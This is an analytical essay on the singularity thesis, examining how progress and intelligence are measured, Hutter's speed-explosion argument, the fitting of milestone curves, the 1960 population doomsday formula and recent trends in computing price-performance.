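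Paul Waldman, a columnist for The American Prospect, thinks people confuse the power of chips with the pace of innovation, and both with the amount of change in people's lives. A first smartphone made a big difference to its owner, but the next one might have twice the memory and a chip twice as fast without making twice as big a difference. Nordmann says a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood than older methods, but doctors already have more such data than they can use, and better diagnosis depends on advances in pathology and physiology.

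Waldman borrows a joke from the novelist Nick Harkaway that if Moore's law produced change directly, 2023 would be "1,024 times as changey as 2013". That number requires a doubling every year. With a doubling every two years, 2023 would be 32 times as changey, which is still absurd. Kurzweil avoids this mistake because he says the overall rate of progress doubles only once a decade. By his estimate, there should have been about twice as much change in 2023 as in 2013, which is much harder to dismiss.

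### Measuring a whole civilisation

The biologists Sharov and Gordon try to measure progress as a whole, not only its fastest part. They define a function as a repeatable sequence of actions that meets a need or helps to achieve a vital goal, such as finding food. Functional complexity is roughly the number of functions an organism or civilisation can perform. For a civilisation, they measure it indirectly by counting scientific publications and patents. The number of publications doubled about every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They conclude that functional complexity doubles about every 20 years.

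Individual technologies, such as DNA sequencing, have doubled in about a year. A technology that doubles annually improves about a millionfold in 20 years, while Sharov and Gordon estimate that the civilisation using it becomes only twice as capable. They attribute the gap to bottlenecks. Investment goes to whichever industries are holding the others back. Better computers help almost everybody while computers are scarce, but once computing is cheap and plentiful, something else becomes the bottleneck and further improvement matters less. They thought computing had reached this stage by 2013, since anyone who needed more could rent it online.

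The explanation is plausible, but computing can become a bottleneck again. Quiggin's November 2026 introduction describes fast-growing demand for AI computing and a boom in data centres, so many firms evidently need far more computing than they have. By Sharov and Gordon's reasoning, cheaper computing would matter a great deal again.

Sharov and Gordon's estimate of a 20-year doubling time is also less reliable than it looks. Doubling the number of papers doesn't necessarily double the number of things people can do. They also use different measures for different periods. For early life they count useful, non-repeating DNA, which doubled about every 376 million years. For the ancestors of humans they use brain size, which doubled about every three million years, and for modern civilisation they use papers and patents. Switching makes sense because mice and humans are about equally complex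 genetically. But nobody knows how much DNA is equivalent to a patent, so the fall from 376 million years to 20 partly reflects the change of measure.

Sharov and Gordon see no sign of an approaching singularity. They expect the doubling time to stay at about 20 years, partly because the doubling time of genetic complexity was stable for billions of years. But they also say that growth sped up whenever a new way of processing information appeared, such as the brain, speech or writing. An advocate of the singularity would say AI is the next such advance.

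### How a yardstick can settle the dispute in advance

If progress means computation per dollar, the singularity thesis is nearly true by definition, because it requires only that the price of computing keep falling exponentially. Progress in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone's life improves, so a critic's examples of slow traffic or unchanged haircuts are irrelevant to the thesis.

Other measures of progress can't grow exponentially for long because they have a maximum. Surveys often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. An average of 5 growing at 2 per cent a year would reach 10 in 35 years and then have to stop, even if medicine had abolished disease by then. It is also unclear what exponential growth would mean on this scale, because somebody who answers 8 is not necessarily twice as satisfied as somebody who answers 4.

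A defender of the thesis could reasonably reject such a scale. People may adjust their answers as their lives improve, so someone who would answer 7 in either of two centuries might still strongly prefer the later one. The defender could also multiply satisfaction by years of life. Someone who lives contentedly for 160 years then has twice the total of someone who does so for 80, and the total has no ceiling unless lifespan has a limit. Kurzweil expects no such limit, so whether his forecast counts as progress could depend on whether satisfaction is multiplied by years.

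The same facts can fit both kinds of scale. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 children die, and mortality then falls by 80 per cent in each of three successive lifetimes, as it did in Nordmann's grandmother's. The number of deaths goes from 100 to 20, then 4, then 0.8. That is 80 fewer deaths per thousand children in the first lifetime, 16 fewer in the second and about 3 fewer in the third, so progress seems to be running out. But the number of children for each death goes from 10 to 50, then 250, then 1,250, which is exponential growth. The first scale is more informative for a parent, since the remaining risk soon becomes very small, but a public-health official who wanted to know whether medicine was still improving might prefer the second.

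Measuring progress by living standards makes the question depend more on evidence, because living standards have no obvious ceiling and do not rise automatically when chips improve. This measure also allows for outcomes between utopia and little change. In his November 2026 introduction, Quiggin writes that even if AI transformed only some fields, society would get "big benefits", along with significant costs. A person can therefore expect AI to be very valuable and still think the Singularity isn't coming.

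### A speed explosion that nobody notices

Good's version of the thesis is about intelligence and treats everything else as a consequence, but intelligence also needs a yardstick. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly. Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks this century may well see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, but he argues that it could happen without anybody experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

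Hutter imagines a society of software minds, such as scanned human brains, in a simulated world like Second Life. These insiders design better computers, machines in real factories build them, and the simulated society runs on them. Hutter calls the ordinary people watching from the physical world outsiders.

Hutter takes the argument for a speed explosion from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and from Yudkowsky. It starts with computing speed that doubles every two years. If the researchers who bring this about are themselves programs, then two years after they match human researchers they run twice as fast, and they need only one calendar year for the next doubling. The doublings after that take six months, then three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinite speed at a finite date. Hutter accepts that physics would probably prevent infinite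 speed, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the society of programs could still become vastly faster.

By the researchers' own clocks, every doubling still takes two years of work. Hutter argues more generally that if a simulated world speeds up uniformly, including its inhabitants' thoughts, the inhabitants cannot tell. At a thousand times the original speed, an hour's conversation takes 3.6 seconds of outside time and still feels like an hour. The inhabitants would notice a change only if they could see out, and then the physical world would seem to slow down and almost stop. They would go on having inventions, fashions and art, and would enjoy "'progress' at a 'normal' subjective pace".

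At first, outsiders could observe a great deal by recording events inside and playing them back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. At a thousandfold speed, one outside day of events would take almost three years to watch. Eventually their equipment could not record everything, and they would have only coarse statistics, such as the heat the computers gave off. The insiders might send summaries at a pace outsiders could follow, but a human brain can absorb only so much. A person who added artificial parts to keep up would gradually become mostly artificial, and so effectively an insider.

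Hutter also argues from information theory that a society short of memory would compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. As the society became more efficient, it might look less like a society to outsiders and eventually seem to them an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole.

So the insiders feel no acceleration, and the outsiders cannot recognise what they see as intelligence. Hutter compares this to the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. He also asks whether a program that gives exactly the same answers as another, only faster, is more intelligent. Quiggin's instantaneous spreadsheet is a modest example of such a program. Because nobody can observe an intelligence explosion, experience and observation would not be enough to establish one, though one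 could still have occurred. The thesis therefore needs a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on either.

### When only some minds speed up

Perfectly uniform acceleration is a special case. If a mind speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each event, so its decisions should improve, as a chess player's do with more time on the clock. But it also receives less information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a few facts.

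If the surroundings speed up and the mind doesn't, the mind gets more information before each decision. Hutter gives the example of a worker who would get more done if their very slow colleagues answered faster. This helps only while the mind can process what it receives, so someone with limited time to read would not become infinitely wise even with instant access to every fact in the world.

In a society whose minds run at different speeds, the fast ones would have an advantage in any contest with the slow ones. But Hutter points out that they would also experience slower social progress. A mind that ran ten times as fast as the rest of its society would experience ten years while everyone else produced one year's worth of inventions.

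The society could also use its extra computing to add minds without making any of them faster. Each mind would then keep the same computing power, so its intelligence would stay limited. A larger society might still invent more per year, and one could perhaps regard it as a single, increasingly intelligent organism, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear sign that groups make better decisions as they get bigger, so adding minds might never amount to an intelligence explosion.

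### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Hutter prefers a definition he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every possible agent a score between zero and one, which is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though a real agent could come ever closer to it.

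A maximum score would rule out an intelligence explosion in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because people can quickly learn the perfect strategy and a computer a billion times faster could not play any better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it means searching every line of play to the end of the game, which is not feasible. Faster computers can therefore keep improving at chess for a very long time, by smaller and smaller amounts.

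Hutter shows that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, which represents perfect play. There is no explosion on this scale. Measuring intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead gives 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, and the value tends to infinity as play approaches perfection. As with child mortality, the change of units turns a curve that levels off into one that never does, even though the program's moves are the same. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, because a program that scores 1 is not infinitely better than one that scores 0.999.

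A ceiling would matter less if humans were far below it. Hutter sees no good reason to think that people are near the top, given how far they are above dogs, and dogs above worms, but he cannot rule it out. If humans were close to the best possible score, machines with enormous computing power would be cleverer than people but not incomprehensibly so, and outsiders could follow a slowed-down recording quite well. Small differences near the ceiling might still have large effects, as when a split second decides a race and the winner takes everything. So the ceiling doesn't refute the singularity thesis, but it makes "exploding intelligence" a poor description of what might happen.

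### What a defender can reply

Hutter himself gives a good reason to doubt that insiders would use new computing power to speed everything up equally, because he expects them to compete for it. Minds that want more computing power will tend to acquire more, survive and copy themselves, while those that don't will become rare. They will use up whatever is available, making it scarce again. More computing power also lets an agent make better decisions, provided its methods can use it. Over time, this competition should produce increasingly intelligent agents, each as close to AIXI as its resources allow. A speed explosion would then probably raise intelligence too, even if nobody inside found the change dramatic.

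The reply is convincing about intelligence but much less so about progress. If every competitor doubles its computing power, none of them gains on the others. Hutter writes that such a world would probably be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants, since the winners would enjoy the struggle and the losers would hate it. Strong demand for computing would show that it was useful in the contest, but not that the contest was improving anyone's life.

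A defender could also say that outsiders can feel the effects of intelligence without recognising it. A patient can benefit from a vaccine without knowing how it was designed. Hutter's outsiders lose track of a society that lives mainly for itself, whereas Kurzweil expects machines to cure diseases and make things for people. If fast minds sent out cures, Nordmann could add them to his list. But the minds would have to wait for trials on real patients, so this is the case in which thought speeds up and its surroundings do not.

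The effects could also be terrible. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. In an outward explosion, people would have to compete for resources with far superior minds, and would probably lose. This would change their lived experience enormously, in ways they would notice without a theory of intelligence, and it would be disastrous for their well-being. Measuring how much life changes is therefore not enough to measure progress.

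Finally, a defender might count the years that insiders live. If a simulated society runs a thousand times faster, its members live through a thousand years for every year outside. Those years may be worth having even if they feel ordinary, and together they would be an immense gain. But Hutter expects cheap copying to make each life seem less valuable, as cheap machines lowered the value of physical labour. He predicts that people with a backup from yesterday would take risks for fun, and that societies might allow anyone to freeze, alter or delete a mind. Measured in years of satisfied life, such a society would make extraordinary progress even if its members regarded any single life as disposable.

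## Does history show progress speeding up towards a date?

As evidence that progress is accelerating, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* charts major events from the origin of the Milky Way to the spread of the internet. The gaps between them shrink towards the present. Other researchers have fitted curves to similar lists, and some of those curves reach infinity, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, before 2030. This method measures progress by counting turning points, so its results depend heavily on who chooses them.

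### The milestone chart

Each dot on Kurzweil's chart is an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so the distance from a billion years ago to 100 million years ago is the same as the distance from 100 years ago to ten.

At least one version of the chart uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who reprinted it in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He dates the first multicellular life to a billion years ago and the next milestone, the rapid spread of animal forms in the Cambrian period, to 430 million years ago, a gap of 570 million years. He places the Renaissance 539 years before 2000 and the Industrial Revolution 223 years before, a gap of 316 years. Both gaps are a little under 60 per cent of the earlier event's age. Where the gap is roughly a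 constant fraction of the age, the dots form a straight line sloping down towards the present.

The gap between two past events must be shorter than the age of the earlier one, so no dot can lie above the diagonal where gap and age are equal. A dot falls far below the diagonal only if two events are very close together for their age, so a list of two or three dozen events, spread thinly from the first stars to the internet, will mostly follow it. Logarithmic scales also make large errors look small. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, getting a gap wrong by a factor of two moves the dot by only 3 per cent of the axis.

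A straight line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose a country has had exactly one important event every ten years for 10,000 years. Its chronicler remembers recent events well and distant ones badly, and writes down only seven.

| Event on the list (years ago) | Years until the next event on the list | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
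| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | none yet | – |

The dots lie almost exactly on a straight line, and the chronicler concludes that history is speeding up towards the present. An equally forgetful successor a thousand years later would draw the same line, but leading to the successor's own time. With complete records, every gap would be ten years and the line would be flat. The chart can therefore distinguish steady change from acceleration only if the list is equally complete for every period.

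The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own list of notable events from some 40,000 years of human history. The gaps between events seemed to be shrinking towards zero within a few decades, and he asked whether this impression was just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. Someone who gave equal space to the past decade, the rest of the past century and the rest of the past millennium would produce a similar list.

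Modis raised the same objection to his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember either of them in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the whole pattern.

He partly answered this in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for historians to have missed much. This is a fair defence of the last 500 years, but it means that the billions of years before the Renaissance, which make up most of the chart, add almost nothing to the forecast. Forgetting also can't explain all of the acceleration, because archaeologists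 are unlikely to have missed an invention as important as the steam engine in the Stone Age, but the chart doesn't show how much of the acceleration is real.

### Modis's two curves

Modis reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen sets of turning points, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar and a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer. The 302 events formed clusters, and he used the peaks of those clusters as his 28 milestones. He acknowledges that one list came without dates, so he supplied them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some of the data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

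The clustering also adds bias, because Modis sorted the events into time bins that get wider further back. Twentieth-century events a few decades apart can count as separate milestones, while events millions of years apart fall into the same bin if they are old enough. This tends to make the gaps between milestones grow with age, regardless of which events the list-makers remembered.

To calculate change from dates, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were about equally important, so the change is I/Δt, where I is the shared importance and Δt is the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as bringing twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. Modis has no separate measurement of change, so his values depend only on how the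 milestones are spaced.

Modis plotted the amount of change each milestone brought against the milestone's number instead of its date. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gain in logistic growth. On the exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous gap. Growth that is exponential per milestone is therefore hyperbolic over time. Modis calculated that on this curve a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

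| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The logistic curve fits the past data only slightly better than the exponential, which overshoots the most recent point. Modis calls these weak arguments and relies on the forecasts. His update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which had twenty more years of data, reported that the exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. The logistic put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) counts all five exponential forecasts as failures.

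The exponential has failed by Modis's standards, because change did not become infinite in 2022. That doesn't show that the logistic is right, because its ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. For example, Modis's own logistic fit to world population from AD 0 to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he admits could be wrong by up to 75 per cent. In his fit to the data since 1950, population reaches about 9 billion in 2040 and then levels off. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis reasonably accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty, but the same criticism applies to the milestones.

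### Would AI count?

Modis thinks people recognise a real milestone immediately, as they did with the internet, or even beforehand, as with nuclear energy. On this basis, he decided in 2025 that AI was a milestone comparable to the internet and dated it to 2023. That was ten years earlier than the logistic forecast date and 14 years later than the exponential one, so the first new milestone since 1995 was closer to the logistic forecast but matched neither.

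He then started again with a new list of 14 milestones, covering only human history from the domestication of fire. He kept three of the old sources and added 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom contributed an event or two. The new curve peaks at about the present and puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with longer and longer gaps after that.

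The new data don't show the slowdown that Modis forecasts. The gaps between his milestones from the Renaissance onwards are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Each is shorter than the last, although they have been shrinking less sharply. The slowdown begins only with the gap of nearly 30 years that he forecasts after 2023. If something as important as AI arrives in the 2030s, his curve will have failed as the exponential did.

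How people group events matters as much as which ones they choose. Modis's milestone for the early twentieth century combines 19 events, among them the aeroplane, radio, Einstein's physics and the First World War. Someone who split it into four milestones would find a sharp acceleration around 1900 and a slowdown since. A defender of the exponential could count smartphones, gene editing and language models as some of the forecast's unfilled milestones, and Modis would presumably reply that none of them is as important as nuclear energy. His own judgement has shifted a little. In 2012 he used Facebook as an example of something that seems important only because it is recent, but the 2025 list includes "social media" in milestone 14.

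Modis has become more cautious about the method. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he calls it approximate and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### Two lists and one hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, noticed that the pattern in the milestone chart is hyperbolic, which Kurzweil had missed when he called it exponential. Both of the chart's scales are logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a curve, while a straight line of this slope represents a hyperbola. Kurzweil's milestones therefore follow the kind of formula he rejected for computing.

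Korotayev, who works at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by its length. A gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. He then looked for the date that gave the best fit to the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used, and found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year. Two centuries before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone per century, and two thousand years before, about one per millennium. In every era, the gap to the next milestone is roughly half the time remaining until 2029.

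Korotayev repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. The best-fitting date was 2027, and the curve was nearly identical. Both fits accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation. Korotayev writes that he had doubted such lists, because of their questionable choices and dates, until he saw how closely these two agreed. He took the agreement as evidence of a simple law of acceleration that had held for four billion years.

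The striking agreement between independent sources makes it unlikely that the curve comes from one author's peculiar taste, but it doesn't rule out a bias that everyone shares. The forgetful chronicler's list also fits Korotayev's formula, with about 1.5 in place of 2.054 and the chronicler's own date in place of 2029. The two real lists share few events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, a period for which Modis has ten and Panov has seven. If people can choose largely different events and still get the same curve, the curve may depend more on how they space out a list than on what happened.

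Only the last few milestones can fix the date of the singularity, and their selection is the most open to argument. Moving the date from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between it and an event two million years ago by 0.005 per cent, far less than the uncertainty about when that event happened. The method also matters, since Panov used a different one on his own list and put the singularity in 2004.

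Korotayev thinks 2027 or 2029 marks roughly where the pattern has to end, rather than when progress becomes infinite, and that the slowdown had already begun several decades earlier. His main reason is what happened to another hyperbola with almost the same date.

### The population formula of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that world population since the time of Christ followed a hyperbola whose value became infinite on that day. Korotayev gives a simplified version of their formula, in millions of people:

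N = 215,000/(2027 − t).

The formula gives a population of 1,693 million for 1900, compared with an actual figure of about 1,625 million, and 3,772 million for 1970, compared with about 3,700 million. An error of a few per cent is remarkable for a formula with two constants. Population growth really did accelerate for centuries. Memory is much less of a problem here than with milestones, because demographers estimate how many people lived and don't have to decide which of them were important.

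The formula implies that the percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Population grows by about 0.5 per cent a year when there are one billion people, and by about 1.9 per cent when there are four billion. The usual explanation is that more people produce more inventions, and inventions such as better farming allow more people to survive. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that connects this to Panov's list. Between one turning point in human history and the next, population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8, and the gaps between turning points shrank by about the same factor. One would expect this if every person were equally likely to make the next breakthrough, and it is probably the best evidence that the milestones reflect something real.

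But the loop stopped working. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1963, three years after the article appeared, and since the early 1970s population has been increasingly below what the formula predicts. In 2000 there were 6.1 billion people, not the predicted 8 billion. For the start of 2026 the formula gives 215 billion, but the actual number is a little over 8 billion.

Modis attributes the break mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. No famine or other physical limit caused it. Demographers call this change from large families to small ones the demographic transition. Inventions still made it possible to feed more people, but people no longer responded by having more children, which broke one of the two links in the loop.

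In 1960 the formula fitted centuries of data very well, and nothing in those data indicated that it would fail within about a dozen years, more than half a century before its predicted date. This is a strong reason not to trust a date in the late 2020s that comes from much worse data. If Fomin is right that the pace of milestones follows the number of people, the pace should also stop accelerating as population levels off. An advocate of the singularity can answer that machines may take over the inventing, and that the number of machines doesn't depend on birth rates. That may be true, but the case then depends on what the machines can do, and a curve fitted to human history can't be used to predict the date.

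### Fewer inventions per head

Counting many small innovations avoids having to pick out a few great ones. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. He found that the rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth, with his fitted curve peaking in 1873. US patents per resident followed a similar curve, peaking in 1916. *Reason* (2005) reported that the patent rate had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999.

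The bias towards recent events should have made the decline look smaller. Huebner points out that the book lists 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, many of which future historians will presumably forget. The decline would have been steeper if he had removed minor improvements like these.

However, innovations per head measure how inventive the average person is, not how fast technology advances. World population grew 3.77-fold in the twentieth century, so the rate per head could have fallen by almost three-quarters without the yearly total falling. Huebner himself says there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. His numbers are better evidence of a rise in the number of people per innovation, a pattern related to falling research productivity, than of slowing progress.

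Huebner's forecasts are weaker still. He assumed that innovation per head, adjusted for population, follows a bell curve, which must eventually fall towards zero. He called the total of all past and future innovations under the curve the economic limit of technology. He estimated that the world had reached 85 per cent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. In 2024 the average person would become less innovative than people had been at the best moments of the Dark Ages. At that rate, about 8 billion people would produce fewer than 25 important developments a year. The limit comes from the shape of the curve he assumed, much as Modis's ceiling does. Huebner also allowed that innovation might instead be approaching the limits of the human brain, and he named AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

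John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a Californian think tank, accepted that human innovation might be levelling off. His review of Huebner's article, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggests that people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs. But he thought total innovation was still speeding up because machines were doing more of it. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005), he gave the modern car as an example of progress that had moved "under the hood". Designing it, organising its supply chain and automating its production take an enormous amount of computation, in steps so small and abstract that nobody lists them as innovations.

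Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) also reproduced a simpler answer from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. He expected engineers to build desktop factories that assemble products atom by atom, which would put technology well above Huebner's curve. He thought this would take many years, and 21 years later nobody has built such a factory.

Smart is right that a list of famous inventions misses thousands of small improvements, and a car buyer can benefit from these without knowing about them. But he could make the same argument if innovation were slowing down, because he explains the lack of visible progress by saying that the progress is hidden. To support his argument, he would need to show that the hidden computation makes cars cheaper, safer or better at an increasing rate.

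## Is computing still improving exponentially?

Computing is easier to measure than invention in general. By most measures it is still growing exponentially, at rates from about 40 to 400 per cent a year, but processor clock speeds have barely risen in twenty years. People often call all of these trends "Moore's law", which makes it easy to cite the growth of one as evidence about another.

### Five measures

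Based on the figures in the digest of Thorstad's paper, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by about 41 per cent a year from 1972 to 2022. This slightly overstates how densely engineers can pack transistors, because the 2022 figure of 114 billion is for Apple's M1 Ultra, which is two chips joined together.

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives a median of 8 million for machines of the 1980s, 182 million for the 1990s and 1.8 billion for 2000 to 2006. A Pentium 4 that Nordhaus priced in late 2005 ran at 3 billion. Desktop processors now mostly run at 3 to 6 billion, at most one doubling in two decades. Engineers used to lower the voltage whenever they shrank transistors, which kept the heat down. Once they could no longer lower it much, a faster clock would have overheated the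 chip, so they used the extra transistors to add processors that work side by side.

The stall in clock speeds removed half of Kurzweil's early explanation for the growth of computing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that engineers put twice as many transistors on a chip every two years and that the transistors also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in two years and doubled in one. If clock speed stays the same, by his reasoning computing power doubles every two years. Training an AI model is affected less than most computing tasks, because programmers can split it into many calculations that run at once.

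Nordhaus also tracked the largest machines. The fastest supercomputer performed 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 and 280.6 trillion in November 2006, a rise of 87 per cent a year. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 ranking in November 2024, performed about 1.7 million trillion, so growth since 2006 has averaged about 62 per cent a year. Part of this growth comes from spending more money on more processors, of which the 2006 leader already had 131,072.

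Training computation, the number of calculations used to train an AI model, depends even more on money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the best chips | 41% | 1972–2022 | Digest of Thorstad's paper |
| Clock speed of desktop processors | 0–4% | 2005–2026 | Nordhaus for 2005, typical speeds now |
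| Price-performance of AI chips | 49% | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of record machines | 68% | 2005–2023 | Kurzweil |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 62% | 2006–2024 | TOP500 |
| Computation used to train the largest AI models | 400% | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Price-performance has two rows because its growth rate depends on which machines one counts and how. Kurzweil plots the best machine of each period, whatever its type. Epoch AI averages the price-performance of the AI chips bought each quarter, weighted by spending on each.

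The precision of the arithmetic also matters, because a chip can do far more calculations per second with short, rough numbers than with long ones, and AI developers have moved to shorter numbers. Our World in Data (2025) uses a fixed 32-bit format for its chart of graphics processors (GPUs, the main chips for training AI), and notes that real AI training is often faster. *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026), a personal data-visualisation page, reports a roughly hundredfold gain in GPU performance per dollar from 2008 to 2023. At Kurzweil's rate of doubling every sixteen months, the gain over those fifteen years would have been about 2,400-fold.

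Other researchers have found a slowdown. AI Impacts estimated in 2017 that the price of the cheapest computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years in earlier decades. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that costs were still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Computing in general has therefore probably continued to improve exponentially but at a slower rate, while AI chips have improved faster.

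Even for AI chips, the record covers only three years. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew by 36 to 66 per cent a year, a 90 per cent range. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone looking at the data in June 2024 could reasonably have concluded that exponential growth had ended.

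Prices also reflect export rules and profit margins, not just engineering. Chinese buyers spent about $18 billion on the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules, and got about a third as much performance per dollar as buyers of Nvidia's H100. Google's chips look like very good value partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit.

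### Since 1850

Nordhaus compared recent progress in computing with progress in the calculator age. His benchmark was the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, switching from addition speed to broader tests as machines did more kinds of work. From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages.

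Chaining different tests together over such a long period could easily have produced a large error, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds respectively. By this measure, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion by the chained index.

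Nearly all the improvement came after the Second World War. A Burroughs adding machine of 1909 was about six times as fast as a clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus found gains of about 3 per cent a year before the 1940s, which he thought was probably close to the average for the whole economy. Using a statistical test, he estimated that faster growth began in 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data almost as well.

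| Period | Time for price-performance to double |
|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

These doubling times, worked out from Nordhaus's growth rates, do not show steady acceleration. Progress slowed for three decades, then became faster than ever, then slowed a little again. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

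Nordhaus's results conflict with Kurzweil's claim that computing's price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950. At that rate it would have improved more than 3,000-fold between 1910 and 1945, but at Nordhaus's estimate of 3 per cent a year it less than tripled. Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors, with sources sometimes differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference.

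In his 2024 book, Kurzweil starts the chart in 1939 and writes in a note that the trend goes back at least to the 1880s. If he means the current rate, price-performance would have improved about a trillionfold between 1885 and 1939. But by Nordhaus's estimates, a calculation on a 1940s machine still cost about one-eighteenth as much as one done by hand. Kurzweil may mean only that there was some exponential growth. In that case, computing before the war was improving about as fast as everything else, which gives little support to a special law for information technology. The fast trend would also have survived fewer changes of paradigm.

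### Kurzweil's projections against his own data

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In a Forbes interview that year, excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy this much by around 2020, based on the semiconductor industry's projections. The curve in his earlier essay reached that level around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the book's twentieth anniversary, claims that by Kurzweil's own data the 2023 figure was too low by a factor of about 100.

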